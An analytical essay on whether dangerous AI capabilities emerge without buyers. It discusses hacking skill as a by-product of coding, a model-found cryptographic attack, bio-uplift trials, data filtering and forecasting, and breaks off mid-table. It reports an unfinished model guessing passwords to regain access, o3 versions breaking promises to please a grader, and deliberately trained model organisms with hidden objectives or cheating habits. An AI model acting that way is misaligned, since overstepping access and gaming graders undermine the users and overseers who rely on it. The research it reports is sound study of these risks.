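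Rivalry can motivate a founder to build AGI without customer demand, because a founder who is sure that somebody will build it only needs to ask who should have it. This reasoning has also spread from one laboratory to another. Musk helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind and later started a competitor, xAI, while former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

Commercial rivalry was also a factor. In October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing a small free model would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new projects to get funding, according to an email that Willison (2026) quotes.

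These letters are unusually good evidence because the writers did not expect the public to read them. The letters became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which a judge dismissed in 2026 after a jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU's *Live updates*). But the lawyers chose which letters to present, and the writers wanted things from each other. Altman was trying to win over a donor who was known to worry about Google, so he would have had reason to mention Google whether or not he shared that worry.

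Public statements deserve more suspicion. While drafting OpenAI's founding announcement, Musk wrote that its "whole point" was to attract talented people, and he acknowledged in the draft that OpenAI would pay less than its competitors. The ideals in the announcement may have been sincere, but they were also meant to recruit people.

Researchers' motives vary, according to Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has interviewed people at the leading laboratories off the record. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, some think it is coming whatever they do, and some want to secure their own future before automation creates a "permanent underclass". She also said that a few influential people don't mind whether humans stay in charge, or would prefer that they didn't. One complained to her at a conference that "the monkeys",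 meaning humans, might still be in charge.

Sun says this last view is not common in the laboratories. Her interviews can show that a motive exists but not how common it is, because she spoke to friends, acquaintances and strangers rather than a random sample. Surveys could measure that better, but the best-known ones cover when researchers think AGI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, not why they work on it.

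Online discussions have also produced speculative lists of possible motives. One has more than thirty, including a salary, the beauty of the problem, bringing back the dead and having a computer for a friend. The person who compiled it pointed out that coolness might be the most common motive and still matter little if the few people who make the important discoveries are driven by curiosity.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, said in an interview, "For the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). He said researchers work on problems that make them curious, such as how to get a computer to recognise what is in a picture, and that few of them start by asking what should happen to humanity.

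Hinton's account of researchers fits the other evidence well. His account of owners fits less well, because a company that loses more than $10 billion a quarter is not making short-term profits. Owners may care about short-term sales and the price of their shares, which would influence them in much the same way. Before 2022, though, there was hardly any income to pursue. Thiel and DeepMind's other early investors earned their 5,000 per cent return when Google bought the company, not from anything DeepMind sold.

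Keep the Future Human offers a way to reconcile these accounts. It describes AI as mainly a scientific problem, driven by curiosity, until about five years ago, and since then as an engineering and product business in which researchers are "no longer in charge". This division is too sharp, since DeepMind belonged to Google from 2014 and some researchers still have great influence because so few people have their skills. But the order is right, because motives other than demand were enough to start the laboratories, and the prospect of sales then helped them raise far larger sums.

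### Does anybody want superintelligence?

Most Americans say they don't want companies to rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 per cent thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development.

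Other pollsters have found similar unease about AI in general. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64 per cent of American adults held that view and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

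Superintelligence could still have a market. Pollsters ask people what they want as citizens, and people often buy things they would vote to restrict. A person can fear superintelligence and still subscribe to a chatbot whose profits would help pay for it. People may also want something that companies say only superintelligence can deliver. Sun told Qureshi that medical and scientific advances are among the most popular things AI could offer, whereas the public dislikes the idea of living on a universal income without work. Curing diseases may take superintelligence or only better specialised tools, and neither pollsters nor customers can settle that technical question.

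Investors have funded superintelligence more directly. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By March 2025, investors valued the company at about $30 billion, although it had no customers and its future customers would have been hard to identify.

The larger investment contracts suggest that investors mostly want a return. The AI Now Institute cites a report that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. By that definition, a highly capable system that nobody paid for would not be AGI. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in 2026, but OpenAI's finance chief said in an interview reported by AI Directory that $35 billion of it depended on milestones such as reaching AGI or selling shares to the public. If a share sale would meet Amazon's terms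 as well as AGI would, Amazon probably doesn't care much about AGI for its own sake.

The AI Now Institute also argues that AGI is a sales pitch, since the promise that it is close keeps money flowing into chips and data centres. If so, investors could keep funding attempts at superintelligence for some time even if no customer ever wanted the result, as long as they believed that customers would want it or that other investors would think so.

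On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

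The proposal makes little sense if a lack of demand will keep companies from building superintelligence anyway. Altman and Brockman evidently expect laboratories to go further without an agreement. Their motives may be mixed, since a limit on every laboratory hurts a company that has fallen behind its main rival less than it hurts the rival. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to cooperate but objected to the suggested measure, how well a model predicts text. He argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

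### Laboratories as their own customers

AI that does AI research needs no outside buyer. The laboratory that builds it is the first organisation to want it and already pays people high salaries to do the same work, so this internal use counts as demand.

A company's own demand for a new model can be very large. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a month on research, and a new model lets it get the same results a month sooner. The model saves the company up to $2 billion, even if nobody outside the company uses it. The company may also reach the market before its rivals, which could be worth more than the saving.

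In November 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done.

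METR's estimate covers one company and the kind of task that is easiest to measure. Progress on vaguer tasks, such as choosing research questions, may have sped up less. But a partial speed-up still makes the delay claim less reassuring. If a lack of buyers would have delayed some dangerous capability by ten years at the old pace, doubling the speed of all the relevant research would cut the delay to five years.

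Automated research also weakens outside customers' influence on what a laboratory builds. A business that dislikes a chatbot can cancel its subscription, but it can't influence a model that works only for its maker. Drexler may well be right that AI can speed up AI research without becoming an agent with its own goals, but this doesn't support the argument from demand, because the laboratory wants the research done and will pay for whichever kind of system does it best.

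Outsiders also can't easily measure a laboratory's demand for its own AI, because internal use produces no sales. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up their own research, which is a sensible precaution only if those developers also want to do so.

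## How do dangerous AI capabilities arise when nobody orders them?

A laboratory that builds AI to speed up its own research wants that capability, but other capabilities appear that nobody inside or outside the company asked for. They are by-products of the training that gives customers what they want. Economists call this joint production, and the argument that dangerous capabilities won't be built without demand depends on it not happening.

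### Wool and mutton

A farmer who raises sheep for wool also gets meat. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, John Stuart Mill described such goods as having a "joint cost of production", meaning that the farmer would have to spend the same money to get either one, even if nobody wanted the other.

Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), gave the example of the wool-producing districts of Australia. Farmers exported the wool, but the meat had to be eaten locally, where there was little demand for it. The price of wool therefore had to cover almost the whole cost of raising the sheep, and mutton was very cheap. Anyone who predicted the supply of mutton from the number of people who wanted to buy it would have been badly wrong. The low price later encouraged businesses to preserve the meat and ship it to buyers abroad.

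Marshall added that producers can usually change the proportions. When cheap foreign wool reached England, farmers bred sheep that put on meat quickly, even though their wool got worse. He made an exception for by-products that are worthless and cost nothing to get rid of, since producers have no reason to alter their amount.

A dangerous capability could fall under this exception because it may earn the developer nothing, and cost the developer nothing if the people it harms are strangers. So we need to know whether dangerous skills come from the same training as useful ones, what it would cost to change the mix of skills, and who would pay.

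### Does better coding bring better hacking?

Software security is a nearly perfect example of joint production. Companies pay a great deal for models that repair code. To repair a flaw, a model has to predict what a program will do in circumstances its author didn't foresee, and an attacker needs to know the same thing.

Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for hacking and attributes its hacking ability to its broader skill with software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

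Anthropic has reasons to say that Mythos Preview's hacking ability arose by accident. That makes the company sound less reckless, and the ability is good publicity either way. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. But the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models, and that two years before, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. So the ability is real, but we have to rely mostly on Anthropic's account of how it arose.

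A later model, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), provides better evidence. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic deliberately did not train either this model or its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on hacking tasks. Any improvement at hacking between the two should therefore come from something else. The table gives results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, with the models' safeguards switched off.

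| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Targets for which it built a complete attack | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working attacks on an old version of Firefox, out of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete attacks on the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code | 2 | 99 | 132 |

One model produced six times as many working attacks on Firefox as its predecessor, without deliberate training in hacking. These attacks would not have worked on an up-to-date browser, since Mozilla had already fixed the flaws and the test left out some of Firefox's defences. Models do get some relevant training indirectly, because they are trained on public internet text about security and practise fixing bugs when they learn to code. This is an example of joint production, in which training a model to code also makes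 it better at hacking. A developer could hardly remove all of that training and still sell a model that programs well.

Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks. If hacking skill simply followed coding skill, the two should have been closer, because on several tests of ordinary programming Opus 5 came close to or beat Fable 5, the public version of the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Perhaps Mythos 5 had training that Opus 5 lacked, or perhaps building an attack takes abilities that programming tests measure poorly. The gap also depends on the test. In the AI Security Institute's tests on simulated company networks, an early version of Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and completed one of the attacks from start to finish in eight of ten attempts.

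My reading of the table would be too confident if it came from a single company's tests alone, but the pattern makes sense.

Customers pay for AI that can fix security flaws, and it has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so AI built for repair also learns to find flaws. Fewer customers need a finished attack, and the skills for building one overlap less with repair work.

### The attack on HAWK

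Cryptography is further from anything ordinary customers ordered. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes how Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. They included Leiden University staff, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

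Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's computing prices. The one researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker could use a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's structure if they could find it efficiently, but didn't know whether that was possible. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One wrongly rejected the crucial idea, but another found a way to make it work.

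The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times less. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

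Anthropic announced a second result, an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version of AES that the model studied normally scrambles a message in ten rounds, and the attack works when there are only seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack but still far from practical. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) judged the two results to be of very different quality. The HAWK attack can be checked by running it, whereas two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident about the AES attack.

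Anthropic did order these attacks, in the sense that it paid for the search. But the search was worth paying for only because the model was already good at mathematics and programming, and the search cost less than a thousandth as much as developing a leading model. Once customers have paid for the model's development, only this small extra cost matters.

The work on AES also shows how a developer can have a model with a capability and not know it. In the first runs, the model concluded that there was nothing to find and stopped. The researcher sent a few short messages urging it to look for something new, and within days it had the main idea. If the researcher had accepted the first result, they would have recorded that the model couldn't do it.

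### Does scientific knowledge help people make weapons?

AI companies also sell to scientists. Anthropic advertises Opus 5's improvement in organic chemistry and in predicting how changes to a protein affect the protein's function. Some of the knowledge that helps a drug researcher could also help someone make a weapon.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two thresholds for the danger from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain, and then use, known weapons of these types, with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

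Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold, but not CB-2. It applies CB-1 as a precaution, because it says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic judged in November that the newer Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capabilities.

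In the best experiment on beginners, AI helped much less than the lower threshold describes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models ran without the filters that normally block risky questions.

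Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain a difference that small. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, and they got further through almost every stage of the work even when they didn't finish. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

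Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial had nine successes in total, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit, and it tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. It is still a good reason not to infer practical help from a model's exam results. Anthropic's precaution is compatible with the trial's result, because the company is trying to determine whether it can exclude the danger, while the trial measured whether the models visibly helped one group of beginners.

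The evidence that dangerous capabilities arise as a by-product is much stronger in hacking than in biology. A model that attacks software works entirely on a computer, where it can try something, see it fail and try again in seconds. But someone in a laboratory has to do the work by hand and may wait days to learn that it went wrong.

### Conduct that nobody ordered

Training can also produce unwanted behaviour. When an automatic grader marks a model's attempts, as with mathematics problems, the developer hopes the model will learn to do what people intend. But as long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that learned to do whatever the grader rewards would get the same marks.

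*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model cares about what its grader rewards or what its developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader valued finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. A model that cares only about what its developers want shouldn't shift towards what it believes the grader values when the two conflict.

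The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later versions also sided with the grader more often on trivial matters of programming style, on average across 14 tests, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. These were unfinished models from one training run, which OpenAI does not sell in that state. Still, nobody set out to make o3 side with its grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that training favours this habit because it earns high marks on many tasks.

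*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), a mathematical study by van der Weij and colleagues, predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Developers use varied training to make a model useful for many jobs, so if the prediction is right, customers' demand for general models makes the problem worse.

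Lack of demand can keep out only the features that buyers can see, so customers can't easily refuse a model whose goal is to please its grader. Whenever someone is checking properly, it behaves the same as a model whose goal is to do what it is told.

Some unwanted behaviour is too much of something buyers like, such as a model's tendency to look for ways around obstacles. Anthropic praises Opus 5 for a test in which it had to rebuild a machine part from a drawing it couldn't view directly. It wrote its own program to extract the shapes from the image file. But when an unfinished version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service, it tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

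Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions or obtain improper access in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the Opus 5 outputs it monitored inside the company. It says these attempts were meant to finish the user's task, not to serve a goal of the model's own. That is reassuring about Opus 5, though a small share of an enormous number of outputs can still be a lot of incidents.

### Can developers take the unwanted part out?

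Perhaps developers can change their models, as English farmers changed their sheep. ITPro reports that while training Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with "efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities, meaning to weaken them more than its other abilities. Opus 4.7 was less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it might have been weaker anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how well the effort worked.

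#### What happens if a model never reads the dangerous parts?

In the most thorough public test of separation, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch after removing documents on biological subjects that could be misused. One filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in the final stage. A gentler version passed suspicious documents from the final stage to a small AI classifier, which let many harmless ones back in and removed about 5 per cent.

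The filtered models did far worse on questions about the removed subjects, and on one type of question they did no better than guessing. The researchers saw no loss of general ability outside biology. The gaps in knowledge persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subjects, more than ten times as many as with earlier methods. Those methods train a finished model to suppress what it knows, which tends to leave the knowledge in place.

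Filtering also took little computation, less than 1 per cent of the amount needed for training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost roughly $9,000 at the rental price Karpathy pays. The share should be even smaller for a larger model, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation needed for training also grows with the size of the model.

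But filtering failed in some important ways:

- The filtered models could use dangerous information perfectly well if someone supplied it with the question, as a search tool might. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but no combination the researchers tried withstood every attack.
- Filtering appears not to prevent bad behaviour. In other researchers' experiments, models that had seen less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers.
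- The models had 6.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the largest published models, and the tests mostly used multiple-choice questions. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from what it had been allowed to read.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because a model can learn it only from a small number of documents. A tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything doesn't depend on particular facts, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

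The same reasoning suggests that filtering training data would work poorly against hacking. A developer could delete articles about famous attacks, but the model would still learn how programs work and how they fail, which is most of what an attacker needs and also what customers pay for. Opus 5 improved at hacking even though its developer avoided deliberately training it to hack, which is consistent with this. A tendency to please the grader would be even harder to filter out, because it comes from how the model's answers are graded rather than from its training data.

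#### Who would pay for the separation?

Even when a developer can remove a dangerous capability at little expense, some customers may lose something they want. Virologists and vaccine makers, for example, have good uses for the biology that *Deep Ignorance* filtered out. A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. This is a weakness of filtering, but it also means a company could serve approved scientists by connecting the model to a library that only they can use. This works only while the company keeps control of the model.

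Anthropic already limits access in a similar way, and in September 2026 it again released one model as both Fable and Mythos. This controls who can use the dangerous capability but leaves it in the weights.

A developer has a financial reason to remove a dangerous capability only if it expects the harm to cost it more than the removal would. Suppose removal would cost a company $20 million in work and lost sales and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm to the world, fifty times the cost. If lawsuits and damage to its reputation would cost the company 1 per cent of that amount, removal would save it only $10 million, so it will leave the capability in.

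Anthropic's caution about hacking shows that companies sometimes do more than this calculation requires, or that they expect to bear much of the harm. A lack of buyers means only that a company loses nothing by removing the capability, so the company still needs a reason to remove it.

### Bad traits made on purpose

Researchers do sometimes give an AI system a dangerous trait on purpose, so they can study the trait. They call such a system a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology, where it means a species, such as the fruit fly, that biologists study in place of something harder to work with.

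In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to secretly pursue whatever the systems that score AI answers would rate highly. They then tested whether four teams could discover this aim without being told what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed.

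Højmark and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks also misbehaved in quite different situations. In their own 2026 study, they checked whether their method could detect the habit in a model known to have it, using a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained to cheat. They measured how far the model's behaviour moved towards whatever it believed the grader wanted. The shift was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

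When a company pays for such a model so that it can test its own inspections, the spending counts as demand for the bad trait. A charity's grant for the same experiment would not count as demand, just as the grants for the H5N1 work did not.

#### How similar is this to making a dangerous virus?

Both kinds of researcher create a small version of what they fear so that others can prepare for it, and both have to show that they couldn't have learned the same thing more safely. The AI researchers' case is easier to make in several ways.

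The flu experiments gave a virus a new ability, while most model organisms get a bad inclination without becoming more capable. A model that cheats at programming exercises, for example, is no better at hacking than before. A weak model with bad aims can't do much with them, as ChaosGPT showed. A virus also spreads by itself if it escapes, while today's model organisms spread only if somebody copies them.

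AI researchers can often use harmless substitutes as well. Højmark and colleagues tested whether o3 sided with its grader by checking which of two equally good programming styles it used, and either result was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with questions that experts had chosen for being related to dangerous work but harmless in themselves. Fouchier and Kawaoka, however, believed no substitute would answer their question.

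Developers who learn from a model organism can also use the result directly, by changing how they train or inspect the next model. The flu researchers, by contrast, depended on governments to look for the mutations in wild birds and act on what they found.

The two cases are most alike in the decisions they raise about sharing information. In 2011, scientists and officials argued over whether journals should print the details of the flu experiments, and AI researchers face similar choices. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the text they had filtered out, because filtering out dangerous documents also collects them in one place. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, weeks before the public heard of it. It has also asked what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher that people rely on, but has not yet settled on an answer.

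The comparison will become closer if the models being studied become more capable. Researchers have a good scientific reason to want stronger models, since results from small, weak ones may not hold for the systems people worry about. O'Brien and colleagues ask for larger and more capable model organisms in their own field. Their model organisms are safer than ordinary models because they have less knowledge. But someone studying hidden aims could make the same request, and a highly capable model with a hidden aim would itself be dangerous.

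## How should a forecaster estimate the chance of a capability without buyers?

Some dangerous capabilities are by-products of training that customers pay for, so nobody has to decide to build them. Any other capability without buyers will be built only if someone decides to fund it. Instead of counting customers, a forecaster can count the groups that might fund it.

### Counting possible builders

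Let *N* be the number of groups that can afford the capability, and let *p* be the chance that any one of them builds it in a given year for some reason other than selling it. If the groups decide independently, they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one builds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 1 per cent, this comes to about 10 per cent for ten groups and 63 per cent for 100. Extra years raise the chance in the same way as extra groups, so there is also a 63 per cent chance that at least one of ten groups will build the capability within ten years.

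The necessity claim means that *p* is exactly zero. Showing that *p* is small isn't enough, because a small chance adds up over many groups and years.

Nobody has measured *p*, the chance that a given group builds the capability in a given year, but a forecaster can sometimes estimate an upper limit. Suppose ten groups could have built something for 20 years and none of them did. If *p* were 1.5 per cent, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of that happening, so *p* is probably lower. But with 100 groups, a *p* of 1.5 per cent would give a 78 per cent chance that at least one builds the capability within a year, so the restraint of a few groups is weak evidence about what many will do.

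### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the same formula applies to people who mean well. In the paper's model, any one of several agents can take an action that affects everybody. Each agent acts only if it thinks the benefits outweigh the harm, but its estimate contains a random error. If the action would do more harm than good, *p* is the chance that an agent's error is large enough to make the action look good.

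Suppose the true value of the action is −1 and the errors in agents' estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with five it is 58 per cent. The most optimistic agent decides for everyone, as in Grace's game, where the maker with the lowest estimate of the risk builds first.

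Bostrom and colleagues give Australia's wild rabbits as one example. Many people could have introduced them, but in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two to hunt. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Sensible agents can allow for the curse by requiring a larger expected benefit before they act when more people could act. In one version of the model, four agents should each act only if they estimate the value at more than 1. In the example above, this rule would cut the chance of a mistake from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that not all agents suffer from the curse. Forecasters can therefore lower *p* for groups that understand the problem, but not for people who build things for glory or out of spite.

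*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has often helped the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is far from clear that more conformity would have improved history, and mention Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. But a forecaster needs to know how common such acts are, rather than whether they are good. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that scientists may now have little reluctance to act alone, since they win prizes for being original and first.

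### How much would someone pay for a trophy?

In a 2022 online discussion, a commenter guessed that laboratories would build AGI "just for the trophy" if it cost $100 million, but would be less likely to if it cost $1 billion. The commenter was assuming that nobody had managed to make money from models that cost $100 million. Companies did make money from models, so we can't check the guess, but a forecaster can still use the idea of a trophy budget, which is the most a group would spend on a capability it doesn't expect to sell.

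Suppose a capability costs $1 billion and a group's trophy budget is $10 million, about the size of the Gates Foundation grant that helped pay for the ferret flu study. The price has to fall 100-fold before the group can afford it. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about sixfold a year. If the price falls equally fast, this takes log(100) ÷ log(6), or about 2.6 years.

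To get the sixfold figure, Ho and colleagues combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score, *C*. They assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the computation used in training, *k* is how much extra computation helps, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b*, a developer can reach the same score with exp(Δ*b* ÷ *k*) times less computation. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The average *k* across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, and exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6.

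The weak point of the estimate is *k*. Two Llama families imply yearly gains of fourfold and twentyfold. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50, where 1 would mean that the price never fell.

#### Other estimates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, but gives half the weight to the cost of running a model rather than training it. Anson Ho, first author of the sixfold estimate, gives a newer best guess of tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). This figure includes the later stages of training, which earlier estimates did not fully capture.

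MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked at how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less computation. The results ranged from a 16-fold to a 60-fold reduction a year, and the author expected about 20-fold for the following year.

| Source | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a 100-fold fall |
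|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 5 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2-fold to 6-fold | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 2.6 years (range 1.2 years to never) |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) | 2 years (range 1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI | 20-fold (range 2 to 200) | 1.5 years (range 0.9 to 6.6) |

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that its result depends mostly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter accepted that later models match these with far less computation. But a capability that nobody has built has no wasteful first version to improve on, so the slower rates probably suit it better.

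Two other trends could shorten these times. Computing performance per dollar grows about 1.3-fold each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). That improvement would reduce the 2.6 years to 2.2. AI may also be speeding up the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. If AI doubled the speed of efficiency gains, the 2.6 years would become 1.3.

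#### What the calculation leaves out

The 2.6-year estimate includes only the price of computation, but a builder also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments. If these costs rise and fall with the cost of the training run, they add less time than one might expect. For example, if the final run uses only a tenth of the project's computation, and the $1 billion covered only that run, the price has to fall 1,000-fold, which takes 3.9 years.

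Costs that don't fall are a bigger obstacle. If the project needs 20 experts at $500,000 a year each, their salaries use up the whole $10 million in one year, however cheap computation becomes. Data could be another such cost. Epoch AI suggests that most of the measured gains may come from better data, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. A late builder who can't get that data may miss much of the gain.

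Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of better algorithms may have made small runs (10^16 operations) only 20 times as efficient, less than the gain from hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the difference with an invented example in which one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient.

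This is mainly a problem for hobbyists. Karpathy pays $3 an hour for each chip. At that price, $10 million buys roughly 5 × 10^24 operations if the chips run at about 40 per cent of their top speed. That is hundreds of millions of times more than the small runs in the study used.

The starting price may be wrong too. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations. At the same rental price, that many operations cost about $210 million. The cost of a capability at that level would fall to a $10 million trophy budget in 1.7 years instead of 2.6. But a reply points out that Anthropic said only "most", so the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

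### A falling price adds builders

A group with a larger trophy budget doesn't have to wait as long for the price to fall. Governments paid billions for Apollo and the Large Hadron Collider, so a few of them could afford a $1 billion capability immediately. As the price falls, smaller organisations can afford it too, and eventually individuals can, as happened with GPT-2.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the "access effect". Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

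We can account for the falling price by letting *N* grow. Suppose one group would consider the project at $1 billion, the price falls sixfold a year, and the number of groups rises in proportion. We keep *p* at 1 per cent.

| Year | Price | Groups | Chance that somebody builds it that year | Chance that somebody has built it by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
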